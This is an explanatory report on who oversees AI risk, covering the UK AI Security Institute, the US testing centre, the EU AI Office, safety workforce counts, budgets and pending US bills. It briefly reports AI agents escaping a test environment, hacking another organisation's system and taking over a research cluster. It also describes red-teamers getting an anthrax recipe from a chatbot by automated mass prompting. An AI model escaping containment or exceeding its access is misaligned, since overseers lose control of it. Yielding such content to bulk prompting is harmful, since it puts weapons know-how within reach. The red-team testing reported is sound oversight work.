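# Who watches AI risk for the public: the institutions that exist and the ones that are missing

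## What it means to have a body that watches AI risk

Oversight of AI risk means finding out what harm AI could do and preventing or limiting it on the public's behalf. Governments began to build specialised bodies for this in 2023. Britain has the AI Security Institute (the UK institute), and the United States has a testing office in its Commerce Department (the US centre). Both are AI safety institutes, the usual name for government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks, mostly without regulatory power. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's AI Act on providers of general-purpose models. All three deal with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and with the companies that build it.

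Older ministries, regulators, UN agencies, universities, charities and the AI companies' own safety teams also do some of the work. Yet people who worry about AI often complain that nobody is really watching. They mean at least three different things by this, and a fact that settles one may not settle the others.

### Three versions of the claim

The mildest version is the staffing claim, that too few people work on AI safety. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated how many people work on safety at AI companies and concluded that they might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

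*Everyone involved, no one in charge*, an October 2026 essay in IPS Journal by a former OECD chief of staff, argues that no single body covers the whole range of AI risks and that, with so many sharing responsibility, no one is in charge. The UN Security Council had met the month before to discuss existential risks from AI. Jobs and inequality never came up because the Council's mandate is peace and security, and many members warned against encroaching on the work of other UN agencies.

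The strongest version, the mandate claim, is that nobody has both the duty to anticipate the risks and the means to act on them. The same essay gives the example of AI ministries, which exist in only a few countries and cannot investigate or penalize what companies do in the market.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. A thousand more safety researchers inside AI companies would weaken the staffing claim but not the mandate claim, because a company's researcher has no public mandate and cannot order a rival to stop. The coverage claim could be true without being a problem. No single British agency protects people from unsafe medicine, food and aircraft, and few people worry about that because each danger has its own agency. An office with a remit over every AI risk would make the coverage claim false, even if it had only ten staff and no powers.

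*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a Chinese-organised World Internet Conference report with contributors from several continents, provides some evidence on the mandate claim. It reviews public information on 24 countries up to 31 August 2026. Sixteen had relatively stable arrangements for spotting and monitoring signs of risk, but only six had them for reporting incidents and near misses, and only five for controlling how developers and users deploy risky systems. The sample served the report's own purposes, and a stable arrangement on paper may catch nothing in practice. Still, the wide gap between sixteen and five suggests that many governments can monitor risks without being able to act on them. These counts provide almost no evidence on whether enough people work on AI safety.

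The same report asserts that no single country or actor can easily cover every step from identifying a risk to responding to an incident. This differs from the coverage claim because it concerns stages of the work, and a body could handle every stage for cyberattacks without ever looking at AI's effects on jobs.

### What there is to watch

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest shared list of dangers. It drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The dangers fall into four groups.

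Misuse means deliberately using AI to do harm. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks. In one competition, an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice build one.

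Accidents can happen without anyone intending harm, for example when someone relies on a fact a model invented, its misleading advice or its faulty code. Agents make this worse because they may act before a person can step in.

Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence published before December 2025, that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that a system of several agents had escaped its test environment and hacked into another organisation's system. Gold described the episode for CNN that August in *'It feels like early COVID'*. It was milder than the scenario Bengio and colleagues had in mind, in which a system is outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, but their reassurance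 now looks dated.

The last group, harms to society, is the most varied. There are early signs of falling demand for junior workers in occupations such as writing. Experiments on manipulation have found AI-generated text as good as human writing at changing people's beliefs. Rights are at stake when officials use AI to help decide who gets a welfare benefit. *Mission critical* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, noted this practice in Britain. The institute also gave the standard example of concentrated power, in which the handful of companies competing at the leading edge may end up steering what becomes basic infrastructure.

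A body that watches AI risk needs different methods for each kind of risk. According to the World Internet Conference, crime, false information and failures in critical systems already do substantial damage, so incident records can track them. Effects on work and education build up slowly, so tracking them takes years of statistics. Evidence about catastrophes comes mainly from tests and expert judgment.

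Nobody has settled which of these count as "AI safety". The Ada Lovelace Institute called the term contested on the eve of the first AI safety summit, when many critics found the agenda too narrow. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. This definition covers bias, privacy and private concentration of power. They also show that people in the field often work with a narrower idea, centred on catastrophic risks from future systems.

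Recent practice has moved toward a narrower definition of AI safety. Partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new UN panel, the 2026 edition of the international report dropped bias, privacy, environmental impact and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. A body can therefore cover all of AI safety under one definition and miss much of it under another, so anyone who claims full coverage should say which definition they are using. Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026) starts from the premise that AI is too vast and varied to be a single subject. If so, it may be a mistake to want one body to cover everything.

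### Seven functions

Watching a risk for the public involves seven jobs, whatever the scope. Air safety is a convenient model because it has had decades to develop all of them.

| Function | In air safety | For AI |
|---|---|---|
| Foresee risks | Analysts study near misses for signs of the next accident | Horizon scanning: organised searching for early signs of future risks |
| Test models | Engineers test a new aircraft design before it carries passengers | Evaluation: structured tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do and how well its safeguards hold |
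| Inform the public | Investigators publish accident reports | Published test results and warnings |
| Set rules | Regulators write standards for design, upkeep and crews | Requirements that developers must meet |
| Enforce them | Regulators ground aircraft and withdraw licences | Inspections, fines, orders to hold back a model |
| Investigate incidents | Investigators recover flight recorders and look for the cause | Access to logs and staff after a model does harm |
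| Respond to emergencies | Controllers clear the airspace and rescue crews go out | Shutting a system down and warning those exposed |

Aviation divides these functions among several organisations. In the United States, one agency writes and enforces the rules, and a separate board investigates crashes and can only recommend changes. They are kept apart because an investigator may have to find fault with the regulator. So a function that nobody performs is a more serious finding than the lack of a single agency that performs them all.

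Comparing AI with aviation has limits. An airliner does one thing, while developers build a general-purpose AI model into thousands of products, and the Ada Lovelace Institute points out that many risks come from the particular use rather than the model's capability. Aviation also has settled standards to test against, whereas Gold notes that AI has no equivalent yet of the protocols that govern laboratories handling viruses or radioactive material.

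### Dedicated or general, advising or compelling

A body that watches AI risk can be dedicated or general. A dedicated body exists for AI, while a general body has some other main job and does some AI work on the side, as the Security Council did in September 2026. General bodies do much of the oversight in the United States. According to Gold, the Commerce Department, the Treasury, the Pentagon and the White House's cyber office all play a part, with little consensus in the White House on who is ultimately responsible.

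*Foundations for the future* (Stix, 2021), a paper on designing institutions for AI governance, argues for creating dedicated ones. Building a new body for the purpose can be quicker and cheaper than reshaping an old one. The drawback is lock-in, because institutions are hard to change once they exist and experts disagree about where AI is heading.

Early experience was mixed on whether new bodies get to work faster than those built on existing institutions. CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 think-tank comparison, found that the UK institute, built from scratch, published a progress report 81 days after its founding. The EU AI Office, which grew out of existing EU structures, still lacked a safety unit head and a chief scientist after more than 104 days. But Singapore also built on an existing institution, and it had already tested a frontier model by attacking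 it to find weaknesses.

Bodies that watch AI risk also differ in whether they can only advise or can also compel. A body that can compel has statutory power, which is authority given by law, for example to demand documents, inspect, fine or stop a release. According to CFG, safety institutes guide regulation but do not make it, and in 2024 the EU AI Office was the only body it compared that had regulatory powers. CFG also cautioned that companies may be slower to trust a tester that can punish them.

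Whether a body is dedicated to AI is separate from whether it can compel companies to act. The US centre is dedicated to AI, but it has access to companies' unreleased models only through voluntary agreements. Its parent, the Commerce Department, is a general body, yet in 2026 it forced the AI company Anthropic to withdraw two models temporarily, using export controls under a law meant for other purposes.

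In October 2026, The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report* described a new White House group, the Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to assess AI's risks and the federal government's responsibilities. Its head must also develop plans for responding to AI-enabled threats, according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind*. This duty to anticipate is half of what is missing, according to the mandate claim. The other half looks unlikely while the president rejects calls for new regulation and backs voluntary audits.

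### From early warnings to December 2026

In 2021 Stix observed that few government institutions existed solely to support AI governance, and expected that countries would need several new ones. Most of the bodies that now watch AI risk were created after that.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (March 2023) is the best-known statement of how few people work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to reliably do what their operators ask. It focuses on systems more capable than the people supervising them. Aschenbrenner compared about 300 alignment researchers with perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning as a whole. The larger figure was a guess, based partly on the 30,000 people who attended one conference. He also thought most of the alignment research missed the core of the problem.

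His essay makes the staffing claim and adds a complaint about quality. It doesn't discuss which public body should watch what, and the remedy he wanted was a billion-dollar research effort. One reader replied that alignment might have no solution, in which case the world would need to slow AI down. That would take somebody with authority, because more researchers could not do it on their own.

A month later, the investor Ian Hogarth wrote an essay in the *Financial Times* urging companies to spend more on alignment research and accept some government oversight, according to Longreads' summary, *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023). That June, the British government appointed him to chair a new taskforce with an initial £100 million (*Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, 2023). The taskforce became the UK institute.

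At the first international summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on AI risk. According to CFG, the American and Japanese institutes had leaders in February 2024, and the EU AI Office did in May. That same May, governments at a second summit in Seoul agreed to link the institutes in a network. A third summit met in Paris in February 2025, and the UK institute changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name that month. By February 2026 the network had also dropped "safety" from its name, and India was the next summit host. According to the World Internet Conference, in July 2026 the new UN scientific panel on AI published its preliminary report, and 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization. In Washington, a June executive order had set up voluntary reviews of frontier models before release, and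 the Super Intelligence Force followed in October. By November the US centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. At the start of December the Force still had about two months to finish its assessment.

Stix's observation no longer holds in its original form, since several governments now have a dedicated body. Aschenbrenner's numbers are also out of date. By 2025, probably more than a thousand people were working on AI safety research and policy, though the AI companies had grown quickly too. Calls for new bodies have continued. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) wrote in October that Congress is unprepared and should quickly set up a bipartisan commission of public and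 private members, as it did to rethink intelligence after the Cold War and again after the attacks of September 11. Such a commission can define solutions, but Congress would still have to enact them.

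## The public bodies that exist, their staff and their money

The three public bodies that deal most directly with frontier AI are in London, Washington and Brussels. Britain's has the most money for testing models, and the EU's has the strongest legal powers. The American body has little of either, although most of the leading AI companies are American. The table gives the latest figures as of December 2026.

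| | UK institute | US centre | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Cabinet Office, since July 2026 | Commerce Department | European Commission |
| Remit | Test frontier models, research risks and remedies, advise governments | Test frontier models, including before release | Enforce the AI Act on providers of general-purpose models |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams (2026) | Probably 50 or fewer, judging by its budget | About 145, of whom 36 are in the evaluation unit (July 2026) |
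| Money | £60m planned for 2026/27; a further £120m announced in October 2026 | $10m in fiscal 2026 | €46.5m to set up (2024) |
| Legal basis | No statutory power over companies | Voluntary agreements; a bill to put the centre into law passed a House committee in June 2026 | EU AI Act, with enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |

Published figures for these bodies often conflict, usually because they refer to different years or because one counts a whole organisation and another only part of it.

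### The UK institute

The AI Security Institute tests leading AI models before and after release, looks for ways to make them safer, and briefs ministers and allied governments. Its website lists research areas ranging from cyberattacks and alignment to AI's influence on people's views. In some tests, staff play the attacker. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report from May 2026, described four of them trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually gave them a recipe. The institute passes such results to the company that makes the model, which tries to fix the weakness.

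Some risks fall outside its remit. When the institute changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in February 2025, the government announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, according to *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, published by DSIT, the science and technology department that then housed the institute. The minister in charge insisted that the institute's work would not change, so the new name may mostly have described its existing work.

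In June 2025 the institute seemed about to leave central government. *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke, described it as separating to become an arm's-length body, a public organisation that runs its own affairs at some distance from ministers. Instead, the government broke up DSIT in July 2026 and moved the institute closer to the centre, into the Cabinet Office, according to the fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. By the start of December the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, was drawing on it directly. He asked it to publish a letter that had briefed him on AI's growing risks, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Access to the Prime Minister gives the institute influence, but an arm's-length body could more easily publish things ministers disliked.

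Sources disagree on how many people work there. The New York Times reported roughly 100 employees in all, while DSIT's annual report for 2025–26 counted more than 100 technical staff alone. DSIT's figure is probably more reliable. The institute's website lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately from its technical staff, so the total must be above 100.

The institute's budget is usually given as £66 million a year, which was correct for 2025/26. DSIT (2025) planned £60 million for each of the next four financial years, or £240 million in total, to "maintain current operations". That meant a cut of about 9%, before inflation, from April 2026, though DSIT cautioned that its figures were a guide. The institute's own website still gave £66 million in June. Mint's *AI oversight* did the same in September and mentioned the £240 million in the same sentence, but the £240 million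 is the budget for the four years after 2025/26, not an addition to £66 million a year.

With the October 2026 Budget, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million, and Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reported the same sum from the Budget itself. The Treasury did not say what period the money covers, although the same announcement spread another institute's £23 million over three years. If the £120 million covers the three financial years from 2027/28 to 2029/30, the annual budget will rise to £100 million. If it also covers the current year, the figure is £90 million. Either would be a large increase, but well below the £180 million a year that results from adding the full £120 million to the existing annual budget.

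A third figure, £360 million, comes from the New York Times report. It is most likely a running total of what the government has given and promised since 2023, and in any case is not an annual budget. It happens to equal £240 million plus £120 million, but the newspaper printed it five months before the Treasury announced the extra money.

The institute has no power to make a company cooperate. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it relies on AI companies' goodwill for access to their models, and that changing this would take legislation.

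### The US centre

The American centre does similar work with far less money. It examines unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI and focuses on what it calls "demonstrable risks", according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). These include hostile groups using a model to help develop chemical or biological weapons, or tampering with American companies' training data.

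The centre formally belongs to the Commerce Department, but in practice the lines of authority are less clear. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (October 2026), a Reuters story based on reporting by the technology news site The Information, said the Commerce Secretary had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre about six months earlier. It said the administration now planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to those two officials. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) called the centre "tiny" and reported that a month later it still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

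The centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's July report *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A figure of about $15 million also circulates, but it includes a loan, so it is a poor guide to the centre's regular annual funding. The UK institute's £60 million is worth about $80 million at the exchange rate the New York Times used in May, or eight times the centre's $10 million.

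The budget puts a rough ceiling on staff numbers. If one employee costs $200,000 a year in pay and overheads, a modest assumption for people with these skills, $10 million pays for 50 people and leaves nothing for computing. The centre could have more staff only if other agencies lent or paid for them.

Politicians of both parties think this is too little. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources". He said the experts it needs could easily earn more at a private company, and suggested recruiting them for limited tours of duty. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill on the centre, said it needs closer to $100 million a year. He had proposed that amount in committee, but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would require. The committee's senior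 Democrat said she would have voted for the amendment.

The bill would authorise $20 million a year. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June, and Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) described it as a measure to put the centre into law and authorise its funding. At the same $200,000 a head, $20 million would pay for about 100 people, close to the size of the British institute's technical staff. A law would make the centre harder for a future administration to close, but it would not guarantee the money, because Congress authorises spending and provides the cash in separate steps.

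### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office has by far the strongest legal powers of the three. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from the companies that build the most advanced models, run its own evaluations and request access to the models. It can fine companies that do not comply up to 3% of their global turnover. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 people a few days before those powers took effect.

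Other figures for the office go as high as 145, but they include all its staff, most of whom don't work on safety. CFG noted in 2024 that the office also has to promote innovation and the adoption of AI, which gives it the widest scope of the bodies CFG compared. Counts of 40 safety staff rather than 36 probably use a different date or a slightly different definition of the team. The figure of 36 is a better guide than 145 to whether anyone in Brussels can check a frontier model.

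The office's €46.5 million was setup funding, which the Commission took from existing budgets, so it should not be compared with the British £60 million as if both were annual. CFG expected the office's funding to be stable because the AI Act requires its work, but did not know how large it would be. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion would be €300 million, more than six times the office's setup funding.

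The Commission designed the office around the AI Act and added the duties of a safety institute, including testing, only when governments announced the international network. Before the office had any enforcement powers, CFG doubted that one body could do both jobs well. It suggested that the office might do better to concentrate on enforcement and leave risk assessment to a new scientific institution.

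### Other countries and the network

Elsewhere the bodies are mostly smaller or less well documented. Japan put its institute inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, where it works on how to design and carry out evaluations. France combined a national computer science institute, Inria, with a public testing laboratory to run regular rounds of evaluation. In 2024, CFG described the funding of both the Japanese and French bodies as unclear. Singapore gave the job to an existing Digital Trust Centre, which had received a grant of S$50 million (about US$37 million) in 2022. Canada set aside C$50 million over five years, about C$10 million a year, which is less than the US centre gets but committed for longer.

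South Korea and Australia joined the network agreement in 2024 before announcing much about their plans. By May 2026, Australia, China and India had formed institutes, according to the New York Times report.

Estimates of how many countries have such a body vary. The New York Times named seven besides Britain and the United States, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri counted ten besides Britain. Neither number is a good measure of capacity, because a country can join an agreement, or give an existing laboratory a new title, without hiring anyone who could test a frontier model.

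The network links these bodies so that they can work on common testing methods and standards. According to CFG, its founding agreement commits members to promoting "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI but leaves each to decide what that means and how its own institute should work. The network coordinates its members but cannot give them orders. CFG's list of signatories includes neither China nor India. At the Seoul summit, governments and companies also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, meaning levels of capability at which a model would pose severe risks without safeguards. In December 2025 the network was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which describes its work better than the old name did.

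Some of the most practical cooperation needs no treaty. The UK institute gives away its testing software, Inspect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that independent evaluators and several other national institutes already use it. Institutes that use the same software can more easily repeat each other's tests. Burnham has also offered the UK institute's expertise to other countries, and the institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

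### How many people work on AI safety

Most people who work on AI safety are outside government. In 2025 the field had the equivalent of roughly 600 full-time staff in technical research and another 500 or so in policy, governance and advocacy. The total of about 1,100 was up from about 400 in 2022, of whom 300 were technical.

These numbers come from a list of 70 technical organisations, three of them inactive, and 49 others. The headcount for each is an intuitive guess based on the organisation's team page, LinkedIn profiles and what it has produced. This method works reasonably well for a charity with eight people on its website, but badly for a large AI company, where the safety team may have no public list of members.

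The company figures are probably too low. The list gives Google DeepMind 30 people, when its safety team may have had more than 40. It also counts only teams that work full time on safety or on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. This leaves out engineers who spend, say, two days a week on safeguards, and there could be a lot of them. At least one error inflates the count, because the list includes one organisation twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

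A more ambitious estimate of the total is much higher. The 2025 version of the count gave higher figures for past years than the 2022 version had, which suggests that each version misses some people already at work who are included in later versions. If the pattern continues, the true number of technical staff in 2025 was 50 to 100% higher than counted, or between 900 and 1,200. Adding the 500 non-technical staff gives 1,400 to 1,700.

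But part of that upward revision comes from a change in method. The 2025 version assumes that each organisation has had its present staff since it opened. An organisation that started with one person in 2010 and had 30 in 2025 is therefore counted as having 30 throughout. This inflates the early years and makes the growth curves unreliable for that period, but it doesn't show that the latest figure is too low.

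The best available figure for 2026 is an extrapolation of just under 1,400 people, about 725 technical and 650 non-technical. It assumes one more year of growth at the previous rates, which were about 21% a year for technical people and about 30% for non-technical people.

Newcomers could push the total higher. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people were due to finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, which is more than the whole field employed a year earlier. Many of them may not find jobs in the field, because employers mostly want experienced researchers who can work without supervision, and there are too few senior people to train the juniors. This shortage doesn't show up in a count that treats all full-time equivalents as interchangeable.

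### Comparing public bodies with AI companies

OpenAI had about 3,000 employees in 2025, up from about 300 in 2021. That was about 30 for every technical staff member at the UK institute and more than 80 for every person in the EU's evaluation unit. The AI safety field worldwide had 1,100 people, a little over a third of OpenAI's headcount, and some of them worked at OpenAI.

The gap between public safety work and private AI development is probably widening. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* cites Wallich, who manages the relaunch of an AI safety fellowship, as saying that public safety staff and investment have failed to keep pace. As a rough estimate, if the number of people building more capable AI grows by 35% a year and the number doing technical safety research grows by 21%, the number of safety researchers per developer falls by about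 a tenth each year and would halve in a little over six years. The 35% is a guess based on company headcounts and the number of machine learning papers, so the estimate is more reliable about the direction of change than about the timing.

Alongside the October budget, the Treasury announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would give a new British biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. That is more than the UK institute's planned three-year budget before the new money. Credits cost a company less than their face value, but this is still a large gift for two companies to make to one laboratory in one country.

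Comparisons within government are in some ways more revealing, because the same ministers set the budgets. For 2026/27, DSIT planned to give the UK institute £60 million, the national measurement system £131 million and the Met Office, which forecasts the weather, £327 million. The government also set up a Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI companies, with up to £500 million. That is more than twice what it had planned to give the institute over four years.

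A ratio such as 1 to 30 compares the effort that goes into testing with the effort that goes into building, but it cannot show by itself that there are too few testers. An aviation authority does not need an inspector for every worker in an aircraft factory. Testers' workload depends more on how many frontier models appear each year and how hard each is to examine. By the spring of 2026 the UK institute had tested more than 30 models in about two and a half years, or roughly 12 a year. At its present size, that is about eight technical staff for each model tested in a year, although many of them work on research instead.

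How small the AI safety workforce looks also depends on the comparison. Its 1,100 people worldwide seem absurdly few next to the some 400,000 employed by the Apollo programme, or the about 690,900 full-time equivalents in green jobs in Britain alone in 2023. But most of those workers were making or installing things, so their closest counterparts in AI are the engineers at the companies. Groups of a few thousand capable people have solved several major technical problems, and an optimist can conclude that AI safety is close to having enough people. The counterargument is that having too few would be a much worse mistake than having too many, and nobody knows in advance how many the problem needs.

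Work that a body cannot do is better evidence of a shortage. The American case is fairly strong, since the president's own science adviser says the centre needs more money to recruit the people who do its testing. A shortage in Europe is plausible, because thirty-six people have to evaluate the models of some of the world's richest companies, but it is less certain because the unit has had its powers only since August.

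The UK institute's most serious recent problem was losing access to new models. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading AI companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that access took 17 days to return. The institute had more than 100 technical staff throughout, but doubling that number would not have let it test models the companies had not shared.

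## The case for a public agency with legal powers

A legal right to test new models might have protected the UK institute's access to them in September 2026. Supporters of an agency with legal powers think testing is too important to depend on companies' consent. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," said Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, in a November release from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, said companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use.

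### Why competing companies do too little

Much safety work is what economists call a public good: people benefit from it whether or not they pay for it, and one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. If a company spends months making sure its model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, people who have never used the model are safer too. But the company bears the whole cost, including any revenue it loses to a rival that released sooner.

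Suppose, for example, that a round of tests and fixes costs a company $50 million and prevents an expected $500 million of harm. If only 5% of that harm would fall on the company, through lawsuits and lost sales, the work saves it $25 million, leaving it with a net loss of $25 million. Society as a whole gains $450 million. A conscientious company may do the work anyway, but it is then at a disadvantage against competitors that don't. A law that requires the same work from every developer removes that disadvantage. Making companies pay for more of the harm they cause would also help, although no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns.

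Competition leads AI companies to adopt some safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that by taking part in the race, Anthropic also pushes its rivals to build more powerful systems faster. Even if Amodei is right, competition only encourages practices that recruits or customers can see.

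### What only the companies know

Outsiders can see little of what happens inside AI companies. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that follows AI closely, listed questions it thinks Congress should make company staff answer under oath. Which models are the leading companies training now, and with how much computing power? Have they withheld any safety test results because the results were embarrassing? What exactly happened when a swarm of AI agents took over an OpenAI research cluster? A hearing can get answers to such questions once, but an agency with the power to demand documents could ask them every month.

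The gap may be growing. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is getting harder to understand why they do what they do (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

Companies share a good deal voluntarily. In September 2026 the heads of six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump under which internal and external auditors would assess safety, but AP describes it as largely a set of voluntary measures. A company can leave a voluntary arrangement, and it has the most reason to leave when a test is going badly. Voluntary testing also puts more open companies at a disadvantage, because a company that hands over a worrying model invites trouble that a more secretive rival avoids.

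The UK institute's 17 days without new models are the clearest example of lost access, though they began with a request from the White House. A British law might only have left the companies facing conflicting demands from the two governments, with their headquarters under American jurisdiction. An American law would be much harder for them to ignore, which is one reason so much of this argument takes place in Washington.

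Someone can accept most of this and still not want an agency that gives orders. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, written in early 2025, called measuring catastrophic AI risks "obviously a government function" and favoured more money for the US centre, but it also counted the centre's lack of regulatory powers as an advantage. The public-good argument by itself supports that position, since a government can pay for tests without forcing anyone to act on them.

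The case for legal powers depends on what happens after a test finds a problem. Miranda Bogen, who used to lead responsible-AI strategy at Meta, said outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). She cited the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation.

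### The comparison with crash tests

A car buyer can't see how a car will crumple in a collision. The manufacturer knows much more, but has a reason to describe the car's safety favorably. So the US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, buys new cars from dealers, crashes them into barriers with dummies in the seats, and publishes free star ratings. It also writes minimum safety standards and can order a manufacturer to recall a car with a dangerous defect.

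The ratings give buyers information that manufacturers would otherwise keep to themselves. Manufacturers then compete for stars, so safety becomes profitable. The agency buys its cars from dealers, so no manufacturer can refuse to supply a car.

An AI agency couldn't rely on buying the models it tests. Access to a public chatbot costs a few dollars, but a model can do harm while its developer is still testing it or using it in-house. The agent that broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform, in July 2026 used a model that OpenAI had not released. An AI agency would therefore need legal powers to get the kind of access that the road safety agency gets by buying cars. Recalls would also work less well, since nobody can recall a model once thieves have copied it.

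The comparison also doesn't justify everything that some of the bills in Congress would do. American carmakers certify their own cars as meeting the standards, and the road safety agency doesn't approve new models before they go on sale, although drugs and airliners do need approval. Crash testing is a good precedent for public tests and for the power to take a dangerous product off the market, but a poor one for licensing every release. AI also still has no agreed standard test equivalent to crashing a car with a dummy inside into a barrier.

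### The bills before Congress

Four proposals would give the US government a larger or more permanent role in overseeing frontier models, but none had become law by 4 December 2026.

| Proposal | What it would create | Who would test models | Power to stop a model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | A legal basis for the US centre and $20m a year | The centre, by agreement with companies | None | House science committee approved it in June |
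| FRONTIER Act | An under secretary of commerce for AI security | Licensed private auditors | Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in July, revised in November |
| MONITOR Act | A licensing system in the Commerce Department | Licensed private auditors | No release without approval | Introduced on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | A regulator in the Commerce Department with its own evaluators | Government staff inside the companies | Commerce could block a release or order an emergency halt | Discussion draft, 2 December |

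H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would change the least. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, said he dropped his $100 million amendment because he lacked a firm estimate. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites two people familiar with the talks who gave a different explanation. They said a House rule stops bills from authorising more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, which is $20 million for the centre. If they are right, the figure in the bill is a poor guide to what the committee thinks the work would cost.

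The FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page draft that Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released in June. Frontier developers would have to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The new under secretary would license the reviewers, private auditors called independent verification organisations. A company that defied the government could face civil or criminal penalties, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported.

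The most serious early complaint was that the June draft would override too many state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged that it would do more harm than good as written for that reason. Trahan's November revision answers much of the complaint by overriding only state laws weaker than the federal one. However, Obernolte has not signed on to the new version, so the bill may have lost its Republican support because of the change.

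*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) ranks the SAFE AI Act as the toughest of the proposals. Unlike the revised FRONTIER Act, it would set binding safety standards. It would also hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect other people. The US centre could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, so it could in effect forbid a company from handing its AI research over entirely to AI.

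Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the emergency powers would start almost at once. If Congress passed it in June 2027, companies would not face most of the new duties until December 2028. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes this sort of mismatch between the pace of AI and the pace of lawmaking.

### After the November elections

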